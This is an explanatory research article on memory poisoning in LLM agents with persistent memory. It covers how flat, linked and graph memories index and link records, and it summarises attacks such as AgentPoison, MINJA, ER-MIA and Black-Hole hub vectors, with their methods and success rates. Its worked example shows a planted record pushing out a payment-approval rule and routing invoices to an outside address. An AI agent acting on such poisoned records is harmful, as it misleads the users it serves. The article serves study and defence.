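# Memory poisoning through indexes and links in LLM agents with persistent memory

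## How an agent's memory is stored, indexed and linked

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) plans steps, calls tools and acts on the results. The model retains nothing between sessions, so it can use information from an earlier conversation only if that information is in its prompt, the text it receives with each request. Persistent memory is a store outside the model that holds notes, facts and accounts of past tasks. The surrounding software copies some of these into the prompt when they look relevant. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind a popular open-source memory system of the same name, gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian in one session and asks for dinner ideas in a later one. Without memory, the agent may suggest chicken. Agents still need memory even when prompts can be longer. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*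 (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) points out that models lose information in the middle of very long prompts, and that rereading a whole history at every turn is slow and expensive.

Memory poisoning is the deliberate planting of false or hostile material in such a store. A planted record has no effect until a later query brings it into the prompt. Whether that happens depends on the index, which selects records that resemble the query, and in many systems also on links between records, which then bring in others. An attacker who influences the index or the links can make a hostile record appear in response to unrelated queries, or make the agent treat unrelated memories as connected.

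### Writing, storing and retrieving

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into a store, a write function that turns the current context into an update of the store, and a retrieval function that turns a query into a selection of stored items. A memory record is one stored item, which can be a note, a fact, an episode or a relation. Many systems add a management step between writing and reading, in which a model compares a new fact with similar old ones, then adds the new fact, updates or deletes old ones, or changes nothing. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the whole cycle the write-manage-read loop.

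Writes happen for several reasons. Dash and colleagues, who studied the agents OpenClaw and Hermes, list four:

- an explicit instruction to remember something;
- a standing policy in the system prompt, such as "save relevant information";
- compaction, in which the agent condenses a long history into a summary because its context window is full or the session is ending;
- the conversion of a completed task into a reusable procedure.

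The instruction itself determines what is stored only in the first case. In the other three, the model selects what to store based on a context that may mix the user's words with web pages, emails and tool outputs. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking provenance, meaning where a record came from, who wrote it and which earlier records it derives from.

For retrieval, most systems rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The system computes one for each record when it stores the record, and one for each query. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query with embedding $e_q$ and a record with embedding $e_i$, it is

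$$s_{q,i} = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{|e_q|\,|e_i|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the two lengths leaves only the angle between them, so the score is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. Top-k retrieval then returns the k records with the highest scores:

$$M_{\text{retrieved}} = \{\, m_i \mid \text{rank}(s_{q,i}) \le k \,\}$$

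Typical values of k are small, often between three and twenty. Because the rule ranks records only against each other, it returns k records even if they all score poorly (unless the designer adds a minimum score), and it leaves out a high-scoring record if k others score higher.

Comparing the query with every record is exact but slow in a large store. A vector index is a data structure that finds close embeddings without the full comparison, but it sometimes misses one. A common kind, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), searches by moving from one record to a neighbouring one.

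### Four designs

The simplest design stores flat records, which are separate pieces of text, each with its embedding, in a vector index. Mem0's base version of 2025 uses this design, although its writing step is fairly elaborate. After each exchange, a model reads the new pair of messages, the ten messages before it and a summary of the conversation, and extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the system looks up the ten most similar records. The model then adds the fact as a new record, updates an old record, deletes one that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. In principle, a false statement could therefore cause the model to delete a true record during this step.

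Mem0 has since dropped that step. Its current open-source version only adds records, which removes one way of destroying a true record. A changed fact is stored beside the old one, so Mem0 relies more on its ranking to return the right version. The ranking now combines embedding similarity, keyword overlap and a match on entities (the people, places and things that a text names). Keyword and entity matches can move a record up the list only if the similarity search has already found it.

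Linked notes add connections between records. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, took the idea from the Zettelkasten, a card-index method in which each card holds one thought and refers to other cards. A new memory goes through three steps:

1. Note construction. A model writes keywords, tags and a short description for the new content. The note holds these along with the original text, the time, an embedding and a list of links. The embedding covers the text, keywords, tags and description together, so what the model writes about a memory helps to determine when it will surface.
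2. Link generation. The system computes the cosine similarity between the new note and every existing one and takes the k nearest as candidates. A model reads the new note next to these candidates and chooses which of them to link to it.
3. Rewriting of neighbours. For each candidate, the model considers whether the new note changes how the old one should read. If so, it rewrites the old note's description, keywords and tags, and the new version replaces the old.

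Mao and colleagues report that in the released code, one model call does both the linking and the rewriting. The rewriting is unusual from a security point of view because whoever causes a new note to be created also gets some influence over old notes that came from somebody else. If the system recomputes the embedding after a rewrite, the old note's position in the index also changes.

The benefit is better answers to multi-hop questions, which require facts from several sessions. Xu and colleagues report that their system had an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) of 45.85 on the multi-hop questions in LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations. MemGPT, an earlier system, reached 25.52 with the same model, GPT-4o-mini.

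Their published retrieval formula is plain top-k and ranks notes by similarity alone. A system can also use links during retrieval through link expansion, which adds records linked to a retrieved record to the prompt, whether or not they match the query. For example, the retrieval call in Theoria, a memory for research papers that Sheverev and colleagues built, returns the top-k items plus the items one link away from them.

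Graph memory stores entities and typed relations between them instead of notes, as triplets such as (Alice, lives in, San Francisco). *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, divides the life cycle of graph memory into extraction, storage, retrieval and evolution. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts graph memory with flat memory. A flat store appends independent chunks of text and returns them by similarity, while a graph store extracts entities and relations, merges duplicates, and returns the local part of the graph around the entities named in the query.

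In Mem0's graph mode of 2025, one model call extracts entities and another proposes relations between them. Before storing a triplet of two entities and their relation, the system compares each entity's embedding with those of existing nodes. If the similarity to an existing node is above a set threshold, the system treats the two as the same thing and attaches the relation to that node; otherwise it creates a new node. Another model call checks for older relations that conflict with the new one and may mark them invalid without deleting them. At query time, the system finds the nodes that match the query's entities and follows the relations leading into and out of them. It also compares the whole query with the text of every triplet.

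Graphiti, the graph engine of the memory service Zep, does the same work but handles duplicates and dates more carefully. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model reads the current message and the four before it and extracts entities, always including the speaker. The system searches for existing nodes with similar names, by embedding and by keyword, and a model then decides whether the new entity duplicates one of them. If it does, the merged node gets an updated name and summary. Relations go through a similar check, but the system compares a new relation only with those between the same two entities, so it doesn't confuse similar facts about different pairs. When a new relation contradicts an old one for the same period, the system marks the old one as no longer valid, consistently giving priority to the newer information. This rule is sensible when a user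 has moved house, but it could also let an attacker's statement override a correct older one.

Graphiti's retrieval combines embedding similarity, keyword search and a breadth-first search that collects everything within a set number of steps from its starting nodes. One optional reordering method favours facts that the conversation mentions often. Graphiti is a partial exception to the complaint about provenance, because it keeps the raw messages and links each derived fact to its source message. Zep's *Context Graph overview* still describes facts as triplets with source episodes.

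Mem0, by contrast, has removed the graph switch from its Python SDK. NewReleases' *Mem0 Python SDK (v2.0.0b0)* lists the removal in the beta that followed the version of 6 April 2026, and graph memory now exists only on the company's hosted platform. Mem0's *Graph Memory* describes a graph with no typed relations. The platform treats two memories as connected if they mention the same entity, and it ranks a memory higher if it is connected to an entity in the query. Results obtained on the 2025 graph mode need fresh tests before anyone applies them to the current product.

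In the fourth design, the agent keeps its memories as ordinary text files, without embeddings or a graph database. An index file (MEMORY.md in some coding agents) describes each of the others in about a line. The software loads the index into the prompt, and the model opens whichever files look useful. The wording of the index lines therefore guides retrieval, as similarity scores do in other designs, and a mention of one file in another works as a link. Sheverev and colleagues trace the memory files of modern coding agents back to MemGPT and its principle that the agent manages its own memory.

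### A worked example

Suppose an agent pays invoices for a small firm, and its memory holds four flat records. The user asks it to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Northgate. The similarity scores below are invented for illustration.

| Record | Content | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| A | Northgate's bank details | 0.82 |
| B | Payments to Northgate above 5,000 need a manager's approval | 0.74 |
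| C | Northgate delivers on Tuesdays | 0.51 |
| D | Copies of outgoing documents go to a certain outside address | 0.12 |

With k=2 the agent receives A and B. It knows where to send the money and that it may need approval first.

An attacker adds record E, which describes Northgate's invoices as routine and scores 0.79. The two highest-scoring records are now A and E. Record B is still in the store, unaltered and with the same score, but it has dropped to third place, so the agent never reads it. Raising k to 3 would bring B back, but a second planted record at 0.76 would push it out again.

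The other case uses only the four original records, without E, and assumes that the attacker wrote D. D is harmless for this query because its score of 0.12 is the lowest, and no reasonable k would include it. If something then creates a link between A and D, and the system uses link expansion, retrieval still finds A and B by similarity but also follows the link from A. It puts A, B and D into the prompt, even though D's score has not changed. Every query that retrieves A will now also retrieve D, which is called co-retrieval, and the model will read the two together. It may well conclude that Northgate's invoice, or the bank details, should go to the outside address.

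Some evidence on whether a model would act on a record as loosely related as D comes from work without an attacker. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories of earlier tasks from the same software project. Memory helped overall, but it also made agents fail tasks that they could solve without it, mainly because they reused a memory without reassessing whether it applied. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, adding unrelated tasks to the history raised the rate of such regressions from 6.3% to 7.6% with A-MEM and from 7.8% to 8.3% with Mem0. Those increases are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence that agents reuse memories uncritically is stronger than the evidence that unrelated tasks cause more regressions.

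### Three targets

Record E attacked B's rank by competing with B for selection, without changing B itself. This works wherever a fixed number of the highest-scoring records are selected. A record that scores well against many queries, called a hub, can be used to attack all of them at once.

B could also drop out of the results without a higher-scoring record displacing it. A vector index search examines only part of the store and computes similarities only for the records it reaches. If the paths inside the index no longer lead to B, the search never considers B's score of 0.74 and returns A and C as the best two. This attack targets whether the search can reach a record. Reading the stored texts would not reveal the problem, since every record is intact.

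The link between A and D is an explicit connection, and merges belong in the same category. If a graph memory wrongly merges Northgate with an unrelated firm called Northgate Holdings, all the facts about the second firm are attached to the first firm's node, and a question about either firm retrieves facts about both. This can mislead the agent even if every fact is true. All the linked and graph designs above create these connections automatically, using a similarity score or a model's judgement, from text that may have come from outside.

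These categories overlap somewhat in real systems. A-MEM rewrites neighbouring records as a result of a link decision, which can change their rank. In Mem0's open-source version, a shared entity only adjusts the scores of records that the similarity search has already found, so it can raise D's rank but cannot add D to the candidate list.

### Three kinds of attacker

Published attacks differ just as much in what they allow the attacker to do, and a success rate means little without that information.

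The most powerful attacker has access to the memory store. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker can insert a few records directly into the agent's database, for instance because a third party hosts it or because it draws on pages that anyone can edit. They also assume that the attacker can inspect the embedding model while preparing the attack.

A weaker attacker has only an ordinary user account. Luo and colleagues assume that this attacker sends normal messages, subject to the same safety checks and rate limits as everyone else's, and cannot look at the memory or call the retriever. Such an attacker can reach other users only if the system stores their memories together. Mem0 advises developers to restrict every search by user, agent or session so that memories do not mix. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents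 via Query-Only Interaction*, argue that many agent frameworks share a memory bank between users, and that an attacker could get around any separation by hijacking an account.

The third attacker controls only content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a document, an email or the output of a tool. Dash and colleagues study this attacker, and treat direct access and shared stores as stronger assumptions outside their study. Their attacker cannot speak as the user and does not know which model is running. To succeed, the attacker must get the agent to write something, control what it writes, and have a future session retrieve it. But they count an attack as successful once the store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it, and report an average success rate of 50.46% across OpenClaw and Hermes. This figure is not directly comparable with those that follow, because most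 other work reports the share of test cases in which the agent gives the answer or takes the action that the attacker wanted.

### Earlier attacks on flat records

Much of the later work builds on two attacks, AgentPoison by Chen and colleagues and MINJA by Dong and colleagues. In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues planted records that are retrieved when a query contains a trigger. The trigger is a short string optimised so that any query containing it is embedded near the planted records, in a compact region away from ordinary queries. They tested agents for driving, question answering and health records, with poisoned records making up less than 0.1% of the store. The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, while the introduction reports 82% for retrieval, meaning that a poisoned record reached the prompt, and 63% for the attack from end to end. The trigger has to appear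 in the victim's query, which limits who can use the method.

MINJA plants records through queries alone, without a trigger or direct access to the store. For example, the attacker asks about one patient's records and adds a hint that leads the agent to reason its way to a different patient. The agent then saves that reasoning as its own record. Over repeated queries, the attacker shortens the hint until the saved question looks ordinary. Across three agents, 98.2% of the injections succeeded, and the attack success rate on later queries averaged 76.8%. Having more honest records sharply reduced success on the hospital dataset MIMIC-III, from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of benign queries rose from 25 to 100, but success stayed above 80% on two other datasets. Dong and colleagues suspect that the MIMIC-III questions, which are short and similar across patients, make the planted records harder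 to retrieve. If they are right, competition for the k places can push out a planted record, as it did record B.

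## False records placed close to true ones

An attacker who does not know what a user will ask can still guess that future questions will concern things already in memory. *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack based on this guess. For each genuine record, the attacker adds a false one whose embedding lies close to it, so a question that retrieves the genuine record will probably retrieve the false one too. In a second version, the attacker knows the questions and places false records close to those instead. The victim's query needs no trigger. The attacker never accesses the database directly and only sends ordinary messages, which the memory system automatically turns into records.

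This attacker cannot see the memory, the retrieval results or the model, but may know which embedding models are popular. As with MINJA, the messages have to end up in the memory that the agent uses to answer the victim's questions.

### The similarity constraint

Piehl and colleagues require every planted record $p$ to lie close to at least one genuine record $i$:

$$\max_i\, s_{p,i} \ge \sigma$$

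Here $s_{p,i}$ is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings and $\sigma$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The maximum runs over all genuine records, so one close neighbour is enough to satisfy the constraint. They call this property imperceptibility, which is a little misleading because a sentence with its words in random order can have it, and anyone reading the store would notice such a sentence at once. The constraint's actual effect is co-retrieval of the false record with genuine ones.

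It makes co-retrieval likely but doesn't guarantee it, because it compares the planted record with a genuine record and not with the query. Suppose the genuine record has similarity $a$ to the query and the planted record has similarity $b$ to the genuine one. The angle between query and planted record can be at most the sum of the other two angles, so the planted record's score is at least

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

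In the Northgate example, record A (the bank details) scored 0.82. A planted record with a similarity of 0.95 to A would score between 0.60 and 0.96 for the same query. It would outrank the delivery day (0.51) but could rank above or below the approval rule (0.74). Mem0 and A-MEM also alter or add to the attacker's text before embedding it, so the stored record may be less similar to A than the attacker intended.

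### Why close embeddings can differ in meaning

The attack depends on embeddings that stay close when the meaning changes. An embedding compresses a whole text into one list of numbers, and training mainly teaches the model to place texts on the same topic close together. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, draw on earlier geometric work to argue that this pushes the embedding of a sentence towards a sum of the embeddings of its parts. A sum is the same in any order, so "the dog bit the man" has an embedding close to that of "the man bit the dog", and adding "not" changes an embedding only slightly.

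Ralev and colleagues trained four embedding models to separate such near-misses, but the models did so only partially and became worse at ordinary retrieval. Retrieval performance fell by 8–9% on three small models, including one from the MiniLM family that A-MEM uses, and by 40% on a larger one.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. One common model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine models in the example placed the negation closer, and the ninth had a tie. The example somewhat overstates the problem, because among the sentence pairs that people rated most alike, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. But a false record only has to rank above the other records in the store,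 most of which concern something else, and the negation was closer than sentences that people rated as very dissimilar 99% of the time.

A text can remain close to another even when it makes no sense. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports that sentences with all their words shuffled kept a cosine similarity to the originals of about 0.73 with the language model T5 and 0.72 with BERT. Neither is a dedicated retrieval model. Piehl and colleagues cite *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020), in which Song, Rush and Shmatikov constructed unrelated texts that language models treated as equivalent.

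*NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) reports the extreme case, in which strings of punctuation and letter fragments had a higher average similarity to the query than the best relevant passage in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and embedding model. Producing them took up to 50,000 trials per query, each of which required reading the similarity score, and strings made for one embedding model worked poorly on others. Random strings made without this search almost never succeeded. Shuffling the words of a genuine record needs no search, because the shuffled text keeps most of what the embedding captures.

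### The experiment

Piehl and colleagues used the long conversations in the LoCoMo benchmark but left out its deliberately unanswerable questions. They tested A-MEM and the version of Mem0 that could still update and delete records, both with k=10, and three open models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and GPT-oss (20 billion). For each conversation, they let the system build its memory, added the false records, and then asked the questions.

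In the content-based setting, the attacker has read the past conversation but doesn't know the questions. Piehl and colleagues tried eight ways of turning a genuine record into a false one. Three produce instructions to deny or ignore the topic, and a fourth produces a statement that there is no information about it (the false denial in the table below). Two change the fact by contradicting or negating it. The last two remove the meaning by shuffling words or corrupting letters. In the question-targeted setting, the attacker hasn't read the conversation but knows a question, and plants one or two records that repeat it with a wrong answer.

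The table gives the change in F1, averaged over four types of question, relative to the same system without an attack.

| Model | Memory | False denial of each record | Contradiction of each record | One false answer per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mem0 | −72.9% | −50.1% | −44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | A-MEM | −13.9% | −10.1% | −40.2% |
| Gemma 3 | Mem0 | −73.6% | −50.2% | −48.4% |
| Gemma 3 | A-MEM | −10.5% | −2.0% | −46.5% |
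| GPT-oss | Mem0 | −71.9% | −50.8% | −51.6% |
| GPT-oss | A-MEM | −4.2% | −2.4% | −48.4% |

The A-MEM figures for Llama look slightly too high. In the published scores by question type, the drop is 11.9% for the denial and 38.8% for the targeted answer, so the claim that one false record per question always lowers scores by at least 40% is slightly overstated. With either set of figures, Mem0 does badly in both settings, while A-MEM loses little when the attacker works from old conversations and nearly as much as Mem0 when the attacker knows the question. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on document collections, lowered F1 by only 4–13% in the same targeted tests.

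Shuffled records cut F1 by 38.4% on Mem0 with Llama and by 6.3% on A-MEM. Piehl and colleagues don't give a retrieval rate for these records, but the large drop on Mem0 suggests that they probably reached the prompt often. A shuffled sentence can do harm even if the model doesn't treat it as true, by taking one of the ten places or making the context harder to read.

Denials did more damage than contradictions. In one example, the store held the date a woman called Gina launched an advertising campaign, and the model answered correctly before the attack. Afterwards, the prompt contained both the genuine record and an instruction to deny the campaign, and the model replied that it had no information. Scoring may explain some of the difference, because a wrong answer on the right topic can share a few words with the correct one, while a reply that no information exists shares almost none. With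 Llama and A-MEM, F1 on open-domain questions rose under the targeted attack, from 8.96 to 12.14.

### How much the numbers can bear

The content-based attack plants one false record for each genuine one, so about half the store is false, far more than the "small number of adversarial memories" that Piehl and colleagues describe. When they combined two kinds of denial, Mem0's F1 with Llama fell by 87.6%, but the store then held two false records for each genuine one. The targeted attack uses one or two records per question, which make up roughly 10% of the memory. Attacking fewer questions would need fewer records, and Piehl and colleagues infer that the damage to those questions would remain. That seems likely, but a test with a single poisoned question in an otherwise clean store would be more convincing.

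Mem0 with Llama also answered poorly before any attack. Its overall F1 was 23.6 out of 100, and its answers exactly matched the reference for 12% of single-hop questions (those that need one fact) and under 5% of every other type. The false denials lowered that F1 by about 18 points. All three models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might notice that two records conflict, or prefer a dated fact to a bare denial. The content-based results on A-MEM weakly support this, since GPT-oss had the best clean scores there and lost only 4.2% to denials. However, GPT-oss lost about as much as the others on Mem0 and on targeted answers.

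Piehl and colleagues also report two success rates per question. The looser rate counts an attack as successful if the score for that question fell, and the stricter rate only if it fell to zero. For denials with Llama, the stricter rate was 75.1% on Mem0 and 28.6% on A-MEM. Neither rate measures whether the agent repeated the attacker's answer, so they aren't comparable with the attack success rates for AgentPoison and MINJA. The looser rate will also include some chance variation, at least on A-MEM, where the model ran at a sampling temperature of 0.5 and its answers would vary between runs.

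### Retrieving more records

A larger k puts more genuine evidence in the prompt but also makes a false record more likely to appear there. Piehl and colleagues measured both effects on Mem0 with Llama. The retrieval success rate here is the share of questions for which at least one planted record reached the prompt.

| k | F1 without attack | F1 with false denials | Retrieval success, denials | F1 with one false answer per question | Retrieval success, false answers |
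|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.60 | 5.79 | 99.55% | 11.99 | 98.59% |
| 20 | 26.14 | 5.55 | 99.95% | 11.14 | 99.80% |
| 30 | 25.57 | 5.20 | 100.00% | 10.20 | 99.95% |

They conclude that a larger k amplifies the vulnerability. The exposure figures are weak evidence for this because they were already close to 100% at k=10. The F1 scores are more useful. Retrieving 20 records instead of 10 added about 2.5 points without an attack, but slightly lowered the score under attack. The relative loss from one false answer per question grew from 49% at k=10 to 60% at k=30. It is unclear how many of the thirty records were hostile, and they may have included false answers to other questions about the same conversation.

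The rise in exposure is clearer at smaller values of k. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), which uses a store of 1,000 records, the attack's end-to-end success rose from 34–39% at k=1 to 67–73% at k=5 and changed little at higher values. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), one set of queries far from the attacker's goal retrieved poisoned memories 3–6% of the time at k=5 and 34–44% at k=15. Much of the exposure at k=15 comes from returning a large part of a small store. The stores held only 40–60 records, so fifteen records picked at random would include a given one 25–38% of the time.

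Retrieving more records can also dilute a false one. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that five false documents had the most effect when the model read three to five documents in total, and less as that number rose to ten. In *DenialRAG* (2026), however, a single false denial stayed effective as clean passages were added around it. Dilution is also limited in the content-based version of ER-MIA, because every genuine record has a false neighbour and a longer list brings in more of both. Attacks split over several records gain more from a larger k, as *MemPoison* (2026) found, because all the pieces have to be retrieved together.

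### Do A-MEM's links help or hurt?

A-MEM's links might explain its small losses in the content-based setting, but no experiment switches the links off, counts the links that false notes acquire, or traces a false note that reached the prompt through one. In their appendix on the two architectures, Piehl and colleagues offer two conjectures that point in opposite directions. Under the heading "linking susceptibility", they write that an attacker could exploit the links to favour false notes or hide genuine ones. Later, they suggest that structured notes and links may dilute the influence of a false record.

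The first guess is plausible because a false note written to be close to a genuine one is likely to have that genuine note among its candidates for linking. Xu and colleagues explain in a figure caption that retrieving a note also brings in the notes linked to it, so the false note could be retrieved even if its own score was too low. Following links could just as well bring in more genuine notes, which is the second guess.

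Comparing A-MEM with Mem0 does not isolate the effect of links, because the systems differ in many other ways. They used different embedding models and sampling temperatures, and A-MEM embeds more text per record. Mem0's update step, which it has since dropped, could also have deleted genuine records, because the false ones always came later. Some of Mem0's loss may come from these deletions rather than from co-retrieval. A-MEM's advantage almost vanished in the targeted results, which is some evidence against links being a strong protection. A later benchmark, *MemoryDojo* (2026), found more harm in later tasks with A-MEM than with Mem0.

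Xu and colleagues have already run the right experiment on clean data. With GPT-4o-mini, multi-hop F1 was 24.55 without linking or rewriting, 31.24 with linking alone, and 45.85 with the full system. Testing the same three versions with false records in the store would show what the links contribute under attack.

### Untested defences

Piehl and colleagues propose defences but evaluate none. A filter could reject suspicious records before storage, and the system could mark conflicting records as disputed instead of deleting one. Labels could show the model whether a record is a fact or an instruction, which seems a sensible defence against the denials phrased as commands. They also suggest ranking records by credibility signals such as A-MEM's link structure, but this is hard to reconcile with the warning that attackers might exploit the links.

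Filters need a better signal than similarity. Keyword overlap would catch Gupta's meaningless strings, but not a shuffled record, which contains exactly the same words as the genuine one, or a negated record, which contains nearly the same words. Ralev and colleagues had more success with a small model that compares two texts word by word, which could tell many near-misses from true matches. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) presents a contradiction detector that can search a whole vector index. On the paper's new benchmark, it ranked contradictions above misleading alternatives three times as often as the previous method, but it seems to work largely by matching the numbers in a sentence, and a bare denial contains none. Even a perfect detector would only show that two records disagree, and choosing between them would require knowing where each came from.

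## Single records that surface for unrelated queries

A false record planted next to a genuine one mostly surfaces for questions on the same subject. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in a collection of 600 newsgroup posts. Passages written for particular queries entered the top five results for 75–88% of those queries, 12–38% of other queries on the same topic, and none of 40 queries on other topics. An attacker who wants one record to appear whatever the user asks needs a hub, a record that the search returns for an unusually large share of queries.

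Hubs also exist without attackers. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and in such spaces a few points are near neighbours of very many others, while most are near neighbours of hardly any. Researchers call this hubness.

### Counting how often a record appears

The basic measure is the k-occurrence count. For a set $Q$ of test queries, it is the number of queries that return record $x$ among their top k results:

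$$N_k(x) = \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}[x \in T_k(q)]$$

Here $T_k(q)$ is the list returned for query $q$, and the bracketed term is 1 if $x$ is on that list and 0 otherwise. A detector then converts the count to a z-score, which gives its distance from a typical count in units of the typical spread. The mean and standard deviation work badly for this, because a strong hub raises both and so partly hides itself. Detectors use the median instead, together with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the counts from their own median:

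$$z(x) = \frac{N_k(x) - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

Suppose a memory holds eleven records, and 20 unrelated queries each retrieve three of them (k=3), for 60 retrievals in total. Ten records appear 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 times, and the eleventh appears 18 times. The median is 4 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1, so the eleventh record has a z-score of 14/1.4826, or 9.4, while the two records with six appearances each score 1.3. Using the mean (5.5) and standard deviation (4.1) instead, the eleventh record would score only 3.0.

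In a large store, most records never appear for any test query, so the median and the MAD are both zero and the formula divides by zero. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) sets a minimum value for the denominator. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computes the median only over records that appeared at least once.

### Why the centre attracts queries

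An attacker can build a much stronger hub than those that occur naturally. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) searched a gallery of 5,000 images with 25,000 text captions, so the average image ranked first for five captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. They then averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions and slightly altered an ordinary image until its embedding was close to that average. The altered image ranked first for more than 21,000 captions. The method required the embedding model's parameters. It also relied on changing pixels in tiny steps, which is not possible with words.

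The average of 100 captions attracted thousands of others because, in many dimensions, records usually lie closer to their centre than to any other record. Suppose that records scatter at random around a centre in 1,000 independent dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each. The squared distance from a record to the centre is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1, so it is about 1,000. The squared distance between two records is about 2,000, because both vary. In two or three dimensions, some record would still happen to lie close by. Over 1,000 dimensions, the random differences largely cancel out, so even the nearest of many thousands of records is usually farther away than the centre.

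Li and colleagues prove a version of this for normally distributed embeddings. Let $n$ be the number of records, $V$ the total variance, $S$ the sum of the squared variances along the main directions of the data, and $\lambda$ the largest of those variances. For a chosen failure probability $\delta$, let $a = \ln(2/\delta)$ and $b = \ln(2(n-1)/\delta)$. If

$$2V - 4\sqrt{S\,b} \;>\; \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bigl(V + 2\lambda a + 2\sqrt{S\,a}\bigr)$$

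then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the centre is closer to a given record than any other record is. The left side is a lower limit on the squared distance to the nearest other record, and the right side is an upper limit on the squared distance to the centre. In the example above, with 100,000 records and $\delta = 0.1$, the left side is 1,518 and the right side 1,115, so the condition holds. With 100 dimensions instead of 1,000, the sides are 48 and 141, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The number of records enters only through a logarithm, so a larger store weakens the effect slowly. Embeddings that vary mainly along a few directions weaken it faster.

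With cosine similarity, a query's average similarity to all records equals its similarity to the central direction multiplied by the length of the average record vector, which is below 1. If the similarity to the central direction and the length are both 0.6, the query's average similarity to the records is only 0.36, which is 0.24 lower than its similarity to the centre. Li and colleagues measured a gap of about that size on real embeddings.

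The theorem assumes that records are independent, but a question and the record that answers it are not. A genuine record that closely matches the query can still rank above a record at the centre, and in the experiments the attack was weaker for queries with many similar documents nearby.

### The Black-Hole attack

Li and colleagues found that the region around the centre of a real collection is almost empty, so anything inserted there has little competition. Their Black-Hole attack inserts hostile vectors into this region. Using a single centre works only moderately well because a collection covers many separate subjects. When hostile vectors equal in number to 1% of the collection were all placed at the overall centre, they made up about 30% of the top-ten results. The full attack therefore divides the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and places vectors at the centre of each.

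For MS MARCO, a test collection of nine million passages, 1% is about 90,000 vectors, though the abstract describes the number needed as small. At 0.1%, the hostile vectors' share of top-ten places fell from 77% to 41% on HotpotQA, another test collection, and from over 50% to 15–17% on the other two. Each hostile vector is a hub for its own region, and covering most queries requires many of them.

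Li and colleagues tested three main scenarios. In the first, the attacker can export all the stored vectors. The table shows the share of top ten results that were hostile vectors in this scenario, for one embedding model, Contriever. An IVF index groups vectors into clusters and searches only the closest clusters, and its compressed version stores approximate vectors. Retrieval success here refers to the top ten results.

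| Collection | Exact search | HNSW | IVF | Compressed IVF | Retrieval success (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 80.9% | 80.0% | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% | 55.3% | 54.4% | 51.7% | 72.6% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% | 58.4% | 57.0% | 55.3% | 72.1% |

The type of index made little difference because the attack depends on where the embeddings lie, not on how the index searches them. The collection and the embedding model mattered more. On MS MARCO, the hostile share was only about 30% with the other two models, so the paper's general figure of roughly 80% describes HotpotQA. With a tenth of the vectors exported, the attack kept most of its strength on HotpotQA (62%) but little of it on MS MARCO (19%).

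In the second scenario, the attacker cannot see the victim's data, so they embed questions from public datasets with the victim's embedding model, cluster the embeddings, and use the cluster centres. This substitute did better than the victim's own vectors on HotpotQA (93% against 77%) and Natural Questions (81% against 53%), and worse on MS MARCO (39% against 55%). It held more than 30% of the places on ten of 14 collections. This is probably because questions resemble each other in form, whatever their subject, so their embeddings occupy a separate region from those of the documents. Centres computed from questions lie in that region, where future questions will also fall. On the four collections where the substitute failed, the queries and documents had similar embeddings, and this advantage disappeared.

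In the third scenario, the attacker adds vectors to a public dataset that comes with ready-made embeddings and waits for others to download it. The added vectors made up 71–76% of the top-ten results on three such datasets.

The attack also worsened the answers of a question-answering system that read from the poisoned collections. Its F1 score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions.

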